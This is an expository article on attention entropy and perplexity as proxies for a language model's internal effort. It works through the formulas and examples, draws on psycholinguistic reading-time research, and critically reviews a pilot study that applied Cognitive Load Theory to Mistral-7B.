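# Attention entropy and perplexity as measures of a language model's internal effort

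## What is internal effort in a language model, and what do the two measures compute?

Attention entropy and perplexity are two numbers that researchers calculate from a language model as it processes text. Attention entropy measures how widely the model spreads its attention over the text so far. Perplexity measures how poorly the model predicts a text, and Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, call it the standard metric for judging a language model apart from any application. Researchers have also used both numbers as proxies, or easily computed stand-ins, for the model's internal effort, which nobody can observe. Internal effort here means how much processing the model does to reach an output. The field has no agreed direct measure of it, and the term needs explaining because, in one obvious sense, a language model makes the same effort all the time.

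### From text to probabilities

A language model takes the text so far and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. A separate program, the tokeniser, cuts the text into tokens before the model runs. It often keeps common English words whole but splits words in other languages into smaller pieces. For example, Jurafsky and Martin count 27 tokens in the 12-word German title of a paper by Einstein. To generate text, software draws one token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again.

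Most large language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, often several dozen. The list at one position after one layer is called a hidden state. Each layer updates the hidden states with an attention step, which brings in information from earlier positions, and then a feedforward step, which works on each position separately.

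In the attention step, several attention heads run in parallel. At each position, a head computes a score for every token up to and including the current one. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that sum to 1 by raising the number *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. The head then takes a weighted average of the information from those positions. For example, if one of four tokens scores about 4.57 higher than each of the other three, it gets a weight of 0.97 and the others get 0.01 each.

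After the last layer, the model computes one score for every token in its vocabulary, and another softmax turns those scores into next-token probabilities. Skeptric's *Measuring a Language Model* (2024) works through this step with GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, on a passage about scientists who find a herd of unicorns. After the words "the unicorns spoke perfect", the model assigns 64.57% to "English", 17.82% to "Spanish" and 2.26% to "Latin", and the other 50,254 tokens share the rest.

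Attention entropy comes from the softmax inside the heads, and perplexity from the softmax at the end.

### Effort when the arithmetic is fixed

Some tokens are much easier to predict than others. After "unic" in the unicorn passage, GPT-2 XL gives "orns" a probability of 99.96%. Yet the model does as much arithmetic to predict "orns" as it would to predict the first digit of the answer to a hard sum at the same position. *Mixture-of-Depths* (Raposo, Ritter and colleagues, 2024) starts from the observation that a standard transformer uses the same amount of computation for each token, even though some predictions need more work than others.

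The accounting makes this concrete. The formula for training computation in *Dynamic Short Convolutions Improve Transformers* (2026) comes, for each token, to

$$6N + 12 \, n_{\text{layers}} \, d_{\text{model}} \, L$$

operations, where $N$ is the number of parameters outside the token embeddings, $n_{\text{layers}}$ the number of layers, $d_{\text{model}}$ the length of a hidden state and $L$ the length of the sequence. The left-hand term is the same for every token. As *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) also notes, the operations outside attention do not depend on sequence length at all. The right-hand term grows with the length of the text, because each token has more positions to compare itself with. For an illustrative model with 8 billion such parameters, 32 layers, hidden states of 4,096 numbers and sequences of 4,096 tokens, the attention term adds about 13% to the fixed term. Doubling the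 sequence length raises that to about 27%. Nothing in the formula refers to which tokens the text contains. At a given context length, a nursery rhyme and a proof cost the same.

Some designs vary the amount of computation per token. Raposo and colleagues built a transformer in which some tokens skip certain layers. In their best configuration, every second layer processed only 12.5% of the tokens. "Early exit" methods stop the computation for a token before it reaches the last layer. Mixture-of-experts models send different tokens through different sub-networks but keep the total computation per token roughly constant.

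"Effort" could mean the amount of arithmetic a model performs. Engineers can count this exactly, but a standard transformer does the same amount for easy and hard inputs of the same length.

Internal effort could also mean the number of tokens a model generates. Reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps, and total arithmetic rises with the length of the answer because every extra token requires another pass through the layers. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, tested whether answer length indicates how well a model reasons. They sampled 25 answers to each question from eight variants of reasoning models on four mathematics and science benchmarks, sorted the answers into five bins by length, and correlated length with accuracy across the bins. The average correlation was −0.59, so longer answers tended to be wrong more often. This is good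 evidence against using length as a sign of quality, but much weaker evidence about effort, since a model could plausibly do more work on the questions it gets wrong.

The remaining sense of effort, which attention entropy and perplexity are supposed to capture, is how much computation the model needs before its answer settles. Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025) suggest in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes* that getting from an input to an output can involve different "amounts" of computation even though the number of layers is fixed. If the eventual answer is already the leading candidate after a third of the layers, the remaining layers still run and use the same compute, but they change little. If the leading candidate keeps changing until the last few layers, more of the fixed computation went into reaching the answer. Chen and colleagues use the same idea when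 they treat a token whose prediction stabilises early as one that took less thinking. This is a reasonable interpretation of what happens inside the network, but there is no independent measurement of effort to check it against.

A working measure of internal effort could help an engineer tell whether a model failed on a long, crowded prompt because the prompt overloaded it. With such failures in mind, Shang, Liu and colleagues (2025) used attention entropy and perplexity as proxies for load in *United Minds or Isolated Agents*. A measure could also help to choose among sampled answers. *Self-Evaluation of Large Language Model based on Glass-box Features* (2024) tested attention entropy as a sign of response quality. Chen and colleagues selected answers in which many tokens settled late, which did as well as or better than a majority vote among the samples with about half the computation.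 Software could also use the measure to decide when to stop early because an input has settled and when to continue computing. Hu and colleagues suggest using their own measures this way, and also to design tests whose incidental demands do not obscure the ability being tested.

### Attention entropy

Take one head at one position, and let $a_1, \dots, a_n$ be its weights on the $n$ tokens it can read. Attention entropy is the Shannon entropy of those weights:

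$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i \log a_i$$

Shannon entropy is defined for probability distributions. It applies to attention because each head's weights at each position sum to 1, as *Knowledge Entropy Decay during Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition* (2024) explains. The head averages over all the tokens rather than picking one at random, so the entropy measures how spread out the weights are, and calling the head "uncertain" is a figure of speech.

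Entropy is high when attention is spread out and low when it is concentrated. Suppose a head attends to four tokens with weights of 0.25 each. Every term in the sum is 0.25 × log 4, so H = log 4, which is 1.386 with natural logarithms or 2 bits with base 2. If the weights are instead 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the large weight contributes 0.97 × 0.0305 = 0.030 and each small weight contributes 0.01 × 4.605 = 0.046, so H is about 0.168 with natural logarithms.

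An entropy such as 0.168 is easier to interpret after taking its exponential. If a head spreads its weight evenly over *k* tokens, H = log *k*, so exp(H) = *k*. For uneven weights, exp(H) is the effective number of tokens attended to, meaning the number that would give the same entropy if the weight were spread evenly. It is 4 in the even example and 1.18 in the concentrated one, where the head attends mostly to one token and slightly to three others. *Paying Attention to Attention* (2018) applies this exponential to the attention weights that a model places on the turns of a conversation and interprets the result as a number of choices. It calls this number "perplexity", which is correct in information theory, but the number does not measure how well a language model predicted a text.

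The effective number summarizes how widely a head spreads its attention, but it doesn't show the shape of the spread. If a head puts half its weight on one token and divides the other half evenly among 100 more, exp(H) is exactly 20, although no group of 20 tokens plays any special role. Removing the dominant token and rescaling the remaining weights to sum to 1 raises the effective number to 100.

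In real models, the first token often takes a large share of the attention whatever it contains. *Contribution Weights* (2026) reports an average attention entropy of 1.21 for Meta's LLaMA-8B with the first token included and 2.61 without it. If the logarithms are natural, these averages correspond to roughly 3 and 14 effective tokens. Anyone who quotes an attention entropy therefore has to state which tokens it includes.

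The largest possible entropy over *n* tokens is log *n*, so a head that spreads its weight evenly scores 2.3 over ten tokens and 6.9 over a thousand. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) removes this growth by dividing H by log *n*, which gives a value between 0 and 1. The even example above then scores 1, and the concentrated one scores 0.12.

The other choice is how to combine heads. A model with 32 layers and 32 heads per layer has 1,024 attention distributions at every position, which papers reduce to one number. *Knowledge Entropy Decay* computes an entropy for each head, averages over heads and positions, and sums over layers. Li and colleagues and *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists* (2022) average the attention weights across the heads in a layer, then compute the entropy. *Self-Evaluation* computes an entropy for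 each head and tries both the average and the minimum.

Averaging the heads' attention weights before taking the entropy can give a different result from averaging the heads' entropies. If one head attends only to the first token and another only to the second, each has an entropy of 0, but their averaged weights are 0.5 and 0.5, which have an entropy of 0.693. Because entropy is concave, the entropy of the average is always at least as large as the average of the entropies. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026), a study of a transformer for tabular data, similarly warns against averaging attention over a batch of inputs before taking the entropy, and treats doing so as an error. Averaging over heads first is better seen as measuring a different quantity. It describes where the layer as a whole attends, but cannot distinguish heads that are each diffuse from heads that each focus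 on a different token. An entropy of 2 in two papers may therefore refer to different quantities, even for the same model and text.

### Surprisal and perplexity

Perplexity is based on the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of that probability, $-\log p$. A token predicted with certainty has a surprisal of 0, and the surprisal grows without limit as the probability approaches 0. In the unicorn passage, GPT-2 XL gives "unic" a probability of 0.04% at its first appearance, so its surprisal is 7.9. At the second appearance, the probability rises to 31% and the surprisal falls to 1.2. Almost any reader would also find the word routine by its third appearance.

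Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprisal over the $N$ tokens of a text:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_i\right)$$

Say a text has three tokens, to which the model gave probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.8. The surprisals are 0.693, 2.303 and 0.223. Their sum is 3.219, their average is 1.073, and the perplexity is exp(1.073), or about 2.92. Multiplying the probabilities gives the same result, since their product is 0.04 and the cube root of 1/0.04 is about 2.92. In practice, software adds logarithms because the products get too small to store. GPT-2 XL gives the whole unicorn passage a probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁶⁰.

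The lecture notes *Probabilistic Language Models 1.0* describe perplexity as a kind of branching factor, the number of choices the model generally faces at each step. A model that gave every token of the text a probability of 1 would have a perplexity of 1. A model that guessed evenly among all the tokens in its vocabulary would have a perplexity equal to the vocabulary size, which is 50,257 for GPT-2 XL. The model in the small example had a perplexity of 2.92, so it did as well as if it had been choosing evenly among about three tokens each time.

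A few poorly predicted tokens can raise this average considerably. In the three-token text, the token with probability 0.1 supplies more than 70% of the total surprisal. The unicorn passage has 46 tokens, and its perplexity, calculated from Skeptric's probabilities, is about 15.3. Including one more token, the end-of-text marker, to which the model assigned a very low probability at that point, raises the perplexity to about 18.3.

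The average is also per token, so it depends on how the tokeniser splits the text. Bits per byte instead divides the total surprisal in bits by the length of the text in bytes, not by the number of tokens.

Perplexity can be computed on a prompt, a reference answer supplied by a person, or the model's own output, and its meaning depends on which is used. Chen and colleagues compute it on the model's own output, where a low value means that the model assigned high probability to what it wrote. Shang and colleagues compute it on known correct answers. They point out that this makes it a diagnostic tool, since the correct answer isn't available when a system is in use. A model that gives a fluent but wrong answer can have low perplexity on that answer and high perplexity on the correct one.

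### Output entropy is a different quantity

The next-token probabilities form a distribution as well, and one can take its Shannon entropy:

$$H_{\text{out}} = -\sum_{v} p(v) \log p(v)$$

The sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary, and the result is called output entropy. It is easy to mistake for attention entropy because both apply the same formula to the result of a softmax, and authors often shorten both to "entropy". Attention entropy measures how evenly a head spreads its attention over tokens already in the text, while output entropy measures how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next tokens.

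Unlike surprisal, output entropy can be computed before the next token is known. It equals that token's expected surprisal if the model's probabilities are correct. If four possible next tokens have the earlier numbers as their probabilities (0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01), the output entropy is 0.168 whichever token occurs. If one of the unlikely tokens occurs, its surprisal is 4.6, so a confident mistake has low output entropy and high surprisal.

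Li and colleagues found a correlation of −0.19 between attention entropy and output entropy over 97,995 tokens of generated reasoning, so either one accounts for less than 4% of the variation in the other. They plausibly suggest that a step in a derivation may have several possible continuations and still rest on two or three premises, while a predictable transition may draw on material from all over the text. They measured attention at a single layer and averaged across heads, so the coefficient could well differ under another definition, but a correlation this weak rules out treating the two measures as interchangeable.

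### Single readings, processes and transfer

Attention entropy and perplexity are static proxies for internal effort. Attention entropy is computed from attention weights and perplexity from final output probabilities, and neither shows how the model arrived at those values. Perplexity averages over many tokens but ignores their order, so token probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1 give a perplexity of 2.92 in any arrangement.

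A process measure, or dynamic measure, instead follows how hidden states or predictions change across layers or tokens. Hu and colleagues make a similar distinction, but they also count a reading from one middle layer as static. In their example, models were asked for the capital of a place like Illinois, where Chicago is better known than Springfield. A mid-sized model, OLMo-2 13B, tended to favour the better-known city in its middle layers and the true capital later on, while the much larger Llama-3.1 405B favoured the true capital throughout. Both ultimately favoured the right answer, so a measure taken only from the final preference would miss the difference in their middle layers.

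Whether any of these numbers measures effort is a separate question from whether it can be compared between models. The length of a prompt in characters, for example, is the same for every model but does not measure effort. Another measure might track effort closely in one model and not at all in another.

A measure can "transfer" from one model to another in three senses. It may keep the same value, so that a text with a perplexity of 20 in one model also has a perplexity of 20 in the other. It may keep the same ordering of inputs, so that if one text scores higher than another in one model, it also does in the other. Or it may keep the same relation to difficulty, so that harder inputs tend to score higher in both models, even if the models order some pairs of inputs differently.

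Skeptric reproduces published perplexities for the smallest and largest GPT-2 models, which share a tokeniser. These perplexities illustrate the difference between value and ordering.

| Test text | 117 million parameters | 1,542 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText-2 | 29.41 | 18.34 |
| LAMBADA | 35.13 | 8.63 |
| WikiText-103 | 37.50 | 17.48 |
| Penn Treebank | 65.85 | 35.76 |
| One Billion Word | 75.20 | 42.16 |

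The texts all have different perplexities in the small and large models, but their ranking is mostly the same. Eight of the ten pairs of texts keep their order, and both exceptions involve WikiText-2, which has the lowest perplexity in the small model and the third lowest in the large one.

The relation to difficulty can even reverse. Chen and colleagues correlated the perplexity of models' own answers with accuracy on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, again across five bins. For DeepSeek-R1-70B, answers with lower perplexity were more often correct, and accuracy had a correlation of 0.96 with negated perplexity. For GPT-OSS-20B at its high reasoning setting, the same correlation was −0.80, so answers with lower perplexity were more often wrong. Accuracy is only a rough stand-in for difficulty, and five bins can easily produce large correlations. Still, choosing low-perplexity answers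 because that worked for the DeepSeek model would have favored wrong answers from GPT-OSS-20B.

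## Why would spread-out attention or surprising text be a sign of effort?

The case for using attention entropy and perplexity to measure effort comes from psycholinguistics, the study of how people process language, though neither was designed for that purpose. Psycholinguists treat the time a reader spends on a word as a sign of the effort it took, and they have found that measures computed from language models help predict that time.

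### Surprising words take longer to read

Surprisal theory holds that the effort of processing a word grows with its surprisal. *surprisal is Not a Theory* (Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues, 2026) traces the theory to two papers. In 2001, John Hale proposed that reading times should follow the probabilities that a parser (a program that works out sentence structure) gives to the possible structures of an unfinished sentence. In 2008, Roger Levy recast the difficulty of a word as a problem of allocating resources.

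The logarithm in surprisal comes from an argument about revising expectations. Partway through a sentence, a reader has expectations about how it will go on, and each new word rules some continuations out. Timkey (2025) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The hiker found the dog" and continues "was a delightful companion". Readers tend to take the dog as the thing found, until "was" makes it the subject of a new clause. Suppose that continuations with "was" in that position had a total probability of 0.02. Once the word appears, they are the only ones left and must sum to 1, so each becomes 50 times more probable. Relative entropy, a standard measure of how far one distribution has moved from another, averages the logarithm of that factor, which gives log 50, or 3.91. The surprisal of "was" is −log 0.02, which is also 3.91. In general, if $s$ runs over the continuations that survive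 a word $w$,

$$\sum_s P_{\text{new}}(s)\,\log\frac{P_{\text{new}}(s)}{P_{\text{old}}(s)} = \log\frac{1}{p(w)} = -\log p(w)$$

So surprisal equals the size of the revision. If mental work is proportional to that size, reading time should increase linearly with surprisal.

Researchers test this prediction with two kinds of data. In self-paced reading, people press a key to reveal each word. In eye tracking, a camera follows their gaze, often to measure go-past time, which is the time from the first look at a word until the eyes move beyond it. Riccio and Maturo (2026) summarize the main results in *The Depth of a Prediction*. Surprisal from language models has predicted reading times in eleven languages, and an analysis of more than 2.2 million data points from six English datasets found that reading time rises linearly with surprisal. Few findings in the field have this much data behind them,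 but the shape of the curve is still in dispute, since some researchers find that reading time follows probability itself and not its logarithm.

Surprisal predicts reading difficulty less well for some kinds of sentence. People read "called" more slowly in "The firemen that the residents called attacked the house" than in "The firemen that called the residents attacked the house". Yet in the slower sentence, the word "the" after "that" already shows the structure, so any surprise should come there, and "called" should be no harder to predict than in the other sentence.

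### Attention as memory retrieval

Another explanation involves memory. At "called", the reader has to work out who called whom, and both the firemen and the residents are candidates. According to cue-based retrieval theory, the verb provides cues for finding the noun that goes with it, and retrieval slows down when several words in memory match those cues.

An attention head similarly compares a query computed from the current token with a key computed from each earlier token, and gives the most weight to the best matches. If several tokens match about equally well, the weights spread out and attention entropy rises. In 2021, the psychologists Soo Hyun Ryu and Richard Lewis therefore proposed attention entropy as a measure of interference between memories.

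Results from sentences like the ones about the firemen support them. Ryu and Lewis (2022), in *Using Transformer Language Models to Integrate Surprisal, Entropy, and Working Memory Retrieval*, found that surprisal at "called" was the same in both versions but attention entropy was higher in the harder one. Dotlačil and Takmaz (2026), in *Energy-Based Transformers as Predictors of Reading Difficulty*, found the same pattern in 24 sentence pairs with a different kind of transformer. Only attention entropy distinguished the two versions at the verb, and only surprisal did at the earlier "the". *A Language Model with Limited Memory Capacity Captures Interference* (2023) simplifies the model further, to a single attention head, and reproduces interference effects from a human experiment.

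Ordinary text is a harder test because its sentences aren't written to isolate one effect. Ryu and Lewis tested both measures on Natural Stories, a collection of ten English stories with self-paced reading times. Surprisal predicted how long readers spent on a word and on the word after it, while attention entropy predicted only the time spent on the word after.

Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Entropy- and Distance-Based Predictors From GPT-2 Attention Patterns Predict Reading Times*, ran a more demanding test. They took attention weights from the top layer of GPT-2 Small, left out the weight on the current token, and rescaled the rest to sum to 1. Writing $\tilde a_j$ for the rescaled weights at position $i$, they divided the entropy by its largest possible value to get normalized attention entropy:

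$$\text{NAE}_i = -\frac{1}{\log_2(i-1)}\sum_{j=1}^{i-1}\tilde a_j\log_2\tilde a_j$$

They also measured how much attention changed from one token to the next, on the idea that redirecting attention takes effort. The most successful of these measures was Manhattan distance, the sum of the absolute changes in the weights. If a head's weights go from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1, where the last weight is on a new token, the distance is 0.6 + 0 + 0.5 + 0.1 = 1.2. Another measure, the earth mover's distance, also counts how far the weight moves along the text, and a third is just the change in NAE.

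GPT-2 often gives large attention weights to tokens that contribute almost nothing to its predictions, so Oh and Schuler also tried multiplying each weight by the size of the vector that the head reads from that token. This generally improved the fit.

They used 770,102 reading times from 181 readers of Natural Stories, and 195,507 go-past times from 10 readers of newspaper editorials in the Dundee corpus. Every regression already included word length, word frequency and GPT-2 surprisal. They chose the best entropy measure and the best distance measure on one part of the data, then tested both on another. The table shows the extra reading time associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in each measure.

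| Corpus | Attention measure | Its effect | Effect of surprisal in the same regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Stories | Normalized entropy | 6.87 ms | 2.56 ms |
| Natural Stories | Manhattan distance | 6.59 ms | 2.82 ms |
| Dundee | Normalized entropy | not significant | 4.22 ms |
| Dundee | Manhattan distance | 1.05 ms | 3.81 ms |

On Natural Stories, the attention measures had more than twice the effect of surprisal and correlated only weakly with it, at about 0.3. But the two attention measures correlated at 0.90 with each other, and adding Manhattan distance to a regression that already included normalized entropy did not significantly improve it. Oh and Schuler also summed the scores of each word's tokens, so a word that GPT-2 splits in two tends to score higher for that reason alone, and controlling for word length removes only some of this effect.

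A more serious problem with the Natural Stories results is that the corpus's original release matched reading times to the wrong words, off by one position. Its maintainers announced the error in May 2025, according to Buxó-Lugo and colleagues. The large effects in the table and Ryu and Lewis's result predate the correction, so it is unclear which word was slowing readers down. The attention effects are small or absent in the Dundee data, which don't have this problem.

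Even the direction of the effect is uncertain. Dotlačil and Takmaz found that higher attention entropy in GPT-2 went with *faster* reading on Natural Stories and in an eye-tracking corpus, and with slower reading only in a third dataset. They used raw entropy, without dividing by its maximum, and averaged over the tokens in a word instead of adding them up, which may explain the disagreement with Oh and Schuler. In their own model, the average score from which the attention weights are computed, which reflects how well the earlier tokens match the query, was particularly useful for predicting reading times. They suggest that this score could be a better proxy than entropy, but nobody has shown this for standard transformers. The evidence that spread-out attention goes with human effort is therefore weak for ordinary text, although it is good for a few carefully built sentences.

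### Larger models predict readers less well

The evidence for surprisal is much stronger, but it depends on which model supplies the probabilities. Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, compared 17 models from three families, with between 124 million and 66 billion parameters. In every family, the smallest model's surprisal fitted human reading times best, and each step up in size made the fit worse, even though the larger models had lower perplexity, meaning they predicted the text better.

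The errors were concentrated on nouns and adjectives, especially names. A large model that has just processed "Elvis" gives "Presley" a very high probability, but people still take time to read a name. On the words most responsible for the trend, average surprisal was typically more than 2 bits lower in the largest model of a family than in the smallest, which corresponds to a probability over four times as high. The regressions offset this by giving each bit of surprisal more weight, which made them predict too much reading time for words like "could" and "and", on which the models hardly differed.

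Earlier studies had found the opposite, that better language models fit reading times better. *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best* (Oh, 2023) reconciled the results by varying model size and training data separately. For most models of a modern size, the fit peaked after about two billion tokens of training text and then declined. The OPT models in the 17-model comparison had trained on roughly 180 billion tokens. On this account, the fit declines mainly because the models have seen far more text than any person could, so their expectations stop resembling a reader's.

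The finding still stands in 2026. Dotlačil and Takmaz describe GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019, as the standard choice for predicting reading times. Several groups have tried to make models more human by limiting their memory, with mixed success. Abishek Thamma and Micha Heilbron reported in 2026 that a human-like fading memory improved language learning but worsened reading-time predictions. Another approach takes surprisal from a model's middle layers. Riccio and Maturo describe a 2025 study of 30 models in which the middle layers fitted several measures of reading time better than the final layer, but the researchers picked the best layer and measured its fit on the same data.

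### From human effort to model effort

All these studies use a model's numbers to predict *human* effort, but that doesn't show that the numbers measure the model's own effort. Word frequency also predicts reading times, and it comes from simply counting words in a collection of text. A number can therefore predict human effort without measuring any effort in the source it was computed from.

The reasons for expecting extra effort in people also don't carry over directly to language models. In surprisal theory, the effort comes from revising expectations after a word arrives. A language model computes a token's probability before it receives the token, so high surprisal cannot show that the prediction took extra work. Any extra processing that a surprising token causes happens at its own position and later ones, which its surprisal doesn't measure. In cue-based retrieval, competition between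 memories takes time, but an attention head does the same arithmetic whether its weights are even or concentrated. Ryu and Lewis list "Transformers have no dynamics" among the limitations of their work.

Perplexity is further removed from the theory, which is about single words. If effort is proportional to surprisal, the effort for a whole text is the sum of its surprisals, but perplexity is the exponential of their average. A text twice as long with the same perplexity would take twice the effort. A rise in perplexity from 10 to 20 would add as much effort per token as a rise from 100 to 200, since both add log 2 to the average surprisal.

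Surprising tokens or spread-out attention may still correlate with predictions that settle late in the network. Reading times cannot test this, because it is a claim about the model's internals.

In *Sparse Brains are Also Adaptive Brains*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) speed up language models by switching off neurons whose activity falls below a threshold. They adjust the threshold using surprisal and output entropy, which they call measures of cognitive load, based on research on human readers. The method made models 20% faster on average and reduced accuracy by less than 2%. They also found some evidence inside a model: higher surprisal went with a change in the pattern of active neurons in natural text, but not in random strings of words. However, a different pattern doesn't necessarily mean more work. Their published formula also raises the threshold by 80% when surprisal is high,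 so surprising tokens get fewer active neurons, which is odd if surprisal marks the tokens that need more processing. Shang and colleagues also applied a theory of human cognitive load to language models, and their work has the same problem that what holds for people may not hold for models.

### Similar surprisals from different computations

Surprisal depends only on a word and its context, whatever mental structures the reader builds. Supporters of surprisal theory see this as an advantage, but Buxó-Lugo and colleagues see it as a weakness because very different processes can produce the same surprisal value. They raise this objection to the use of language models in psycholinguistics, and it applies equally to measuring a model's effort.

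Buxó-Lugo and colleagues compared three models of similar size: GPT-2, Pythia-160M and RoBERTa, which fills in masked words using the text on both sides. They used 3,085 sentences with a missing word, usually the last, and about 52,000 completions that people had suggested. The final probabilities of GPT-2 and Pythia had a correlation of 0.92. The researchers then used the logit lens, which applies a model's final output matrix to an earlier layer to see what the model would predict at that point. In Pythia, the probabilities of the human answers rose gradually from layer to layer, while in GPT-2 and RoBERTa they changed sharply at the very end.

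A second experiment used 2,398 sentence openings and counted how many of each layer's top ten guesses were real words. GPT-2's guesses were mostly words throughout, apart from a dip just before the last layer. Pythia's early guesses were mainly strings of brackets and symbols. RoBERTa's guesses started as words, turned into fragments in the middle layers, and then returned to words.

Some of this contrast may come from the logit lens. GPT-2 and RoBERTa use the same matrix to read tokens in and write predictions out, while Pythia uses separate ones. Pythia's early layers can therefore look like nonsense through the lens even if they hold useful information. The experiments also compare models whose probabilities are similar but not identical. Regardless of these details, a prediction that settles early can end at the same probability as one that settles late. Surprisal also seems to leave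 out part of what makes reading hard for people. *Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs* (2026) found that abrupt turns in a model's hidden states from word to word predict slower reading, almost independently of surprisal.

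## What happened when the two measures were used on a language model?

In a pilot study, Shang and colleagues used attention entropy and perplexity to measure how much a task burdens a language model. They wanted to explain why models given long, crowded prompts fail at tasks they can otherwise do, and took their explanation from a theory about students.

### Cognitive Load Theory

Cognitive Load Theory is a theory of teaching based on the limits of working memory, where people hold whatever they are thinking about at the moment. Yilun Zhang's *Cognitive Load-Aware Inference* (2025) describes three kinds of load on working memory. Intrinsic load comes from the material and grows with the number of connected elements a learner must consider together. A single foreign word imposes little, while a grammar rule that links tense, word order and parts of speech imposes a lot. Extraneous load comes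 from poor presentation, such as a diagram printed far from the text that explains it. Germane load is the useful work of building lasting knowledge. If the total load exceeds the capacity of working memory, learning suffers.

Intrinsic load also depends on the learner, since an expert finds the same material easier than a novice does. If the same is true of language models, an accurate measure of load should often give different values for the same text in different models. It is hard to distinguish these differences from ones that have nothing to do with load.

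Shang and colleagues treat a model's attention as its working memory by functional analogy, without claiming that the mechanisms match. In their account, load is different from length. Listing 100 countries and their capitals takes a long answer but creates little load, because the model can retrieve each fact separately, while a short puzzle with many interacting constraints creates a high load.

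The researchers chose attention entropy because it seems to reflect how many "information chunks" a model uses at once. They chose perplexity as a measure of processing fluency, which is how easily information is processed. Research on human judgment has found that people's confidence tracks the difficulty of a task as long as they aren't overloaded.

### Attention entropy and graded arithmetic

The pilot used Mistral-7B-v0.3, an open model with about 7 billion parameters. For attention entropy, Shang and colleagues built a set of arithmetic problems at four levels of difficulty, from simple to multi-step. They kept to one subject and one question format because attention entropy is sensitive to a prompt's structure and content. For the same reason, they advise against comparing entropies across different kinds of task, even within one model.

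They averaged attention entropy over all heads and layers, and measured each level with and without written reasoning steps. The third column below converts the entropies into effective numbers of tokens, assuming they used natural logarithms.

| Difficulty | Entropy without reasoning | Effective tokens | Entropy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 4.442 | 85 | 4.439 |
| Level 2 | 4.796 | 121 | 4.726 |
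| Level 3 | 5.043 | 155 | 4.937 |
| Level 4 | 6.101 | 446 | 5.920 |

Entropy rises at every step, as the analogy predicts. Almost two thirds of the rise comes between Levels 3 and 4, and Shang and colleagues report Level 4 only in an appendix.

Prompt length could explain some or all of this, because an attention head can reach a higher entropy when it has more tokens to attend to. Shang and colleagues contradict themselves on whether they controlled for length. They write that they matched input length across levels when describing the experiment, but within each level when listing their controls. Matching within each level would allow harder problems to be longer.

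Prompt length could account for the whole rise in entropy unless the prompts were equally long at every level. When a head spreads its attention over the same fraction of a longer prompt, its entropy increases by the logarithm of the ratio of the two lengths. A rise from 4.442 to 6.101 would require prompts about 5.3 times as long, and a multi-step problem can easily be five times as long as a simple sum.

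The entropies put a lower limit on prompt length. With natural logarithms, the value of 6.10 at Level 4 needs at least 446 tokens of context, even if every head spreads its weight evenly. Real heads don't, so the prompts must have been longer. If lengths also matched across levels, the simplest problems came with more than 446 tokens, most of which can't have been arithmetic. With base-2 logarithms, the minimum drops to 69 tokens, which is much easier to reconcile with matched lengths. Shang and colleagues state neither the base nor the lengths. Li and colleagues limit the effect of text length by dividing entropy by log *n* and also recomputing it on only the first 256 positions of each text.

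Shang and colleagues argue against the length explanation. Written reasoning makes the context longer, which should raise entropy, but entropy fell at all four levels. At Level 4, the effective number of tokens fell from 446 to 372. This is good evidence that entropy doesn't simply follow length. It is weaker evidence against length as the cause of the rise between levels, because adding reasoning also changes what the text contains. For example, when one step restates an intermediate result, the next step has something nearby to attend to.

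Reasoning lowered attention entropy but added tokens, so the runs with lower entropy involved more computation in total. Shang and colleagues interpret the drop as offloading, where writing out steps reduces how much the model has to process at once. If so, attention entropy would measure the load of a single step rather than the whole run, and a model could do a great deal of work while its entropy stayed low.

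The reliability of the numbers is hard to judge because Shang and colleagues don't give error bars or the number of problems, although elsewhere in the paper they estimate standard errors for their benchmark scores from 2,000 resamples. The difference of 0.003 at Level 1 could easily be noise. The overall rise is much larger, but four unrelated averages would be in increasing order by chance one time in 24. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026) sets a better standard by reporting attention entropy in natural logarithms for each layer, stating the largest possible value for each type of model, and warning that lower entropy doesn't imply better performance. In several of its examples, entropy falls in deeper layers, a pattern that an average over all layers would hide.

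### Perplexity and longer instructions

The second experiment used FLASK, a set of questions labeled by the skills and knowledge they require. Shang and colleagues paired questions from the same category, one labeled as needing expert knowledge and one not. For each question, they supplied the correct answer and measured Mistral's perplexity on it.

They then varied the instructions. Level 1 had none, and Level 2 added "Think step by step." Level 3 also asked the model to focus on factuality and logical reasoning. Level 4 named particular strategies, and Level 5 gave full instructions for several frameworks.

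| Instructions | Perplexity, hard questions | Average surprisal, hard questions | Perplexity, easy questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 120.5 | 4.79 | 3.37 |
| Level 2 | 89.0 | 4.49 | 3.42 |
| Level 3 | 85.4 | 4.45 | 3.45 |
| Level 4 | 92.5 | 4.53 | 3.46 |
| Level 5 | 100.7 | 4.61 | 3.46 |

Shang and colleagues explain the whole pattern with Cognitive Load Theory. They argue that on hard questions, some guidance reduces the load but more guidance adds to it, while on easy questions even a little guidance is redundant. The main text again includes only Levels 1 to 3, so the increase that suggests overload appears only in the appendix.

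The size of these changes is easier to judge from the logarithm of perplexity, which is the average surprisal per token. On hard questions it falls from 4.79 to 4.45, and nearly 90% of that fall comes from adding "Think step by step." The longest instructions raise it again to 4.61, undoing about half of the improvement, but the model still predicts the answers better with them than with no instructions. On easy questions, average surprisal rises by less than 0.03, which is too little to support a redundancy effect without some measure of error.

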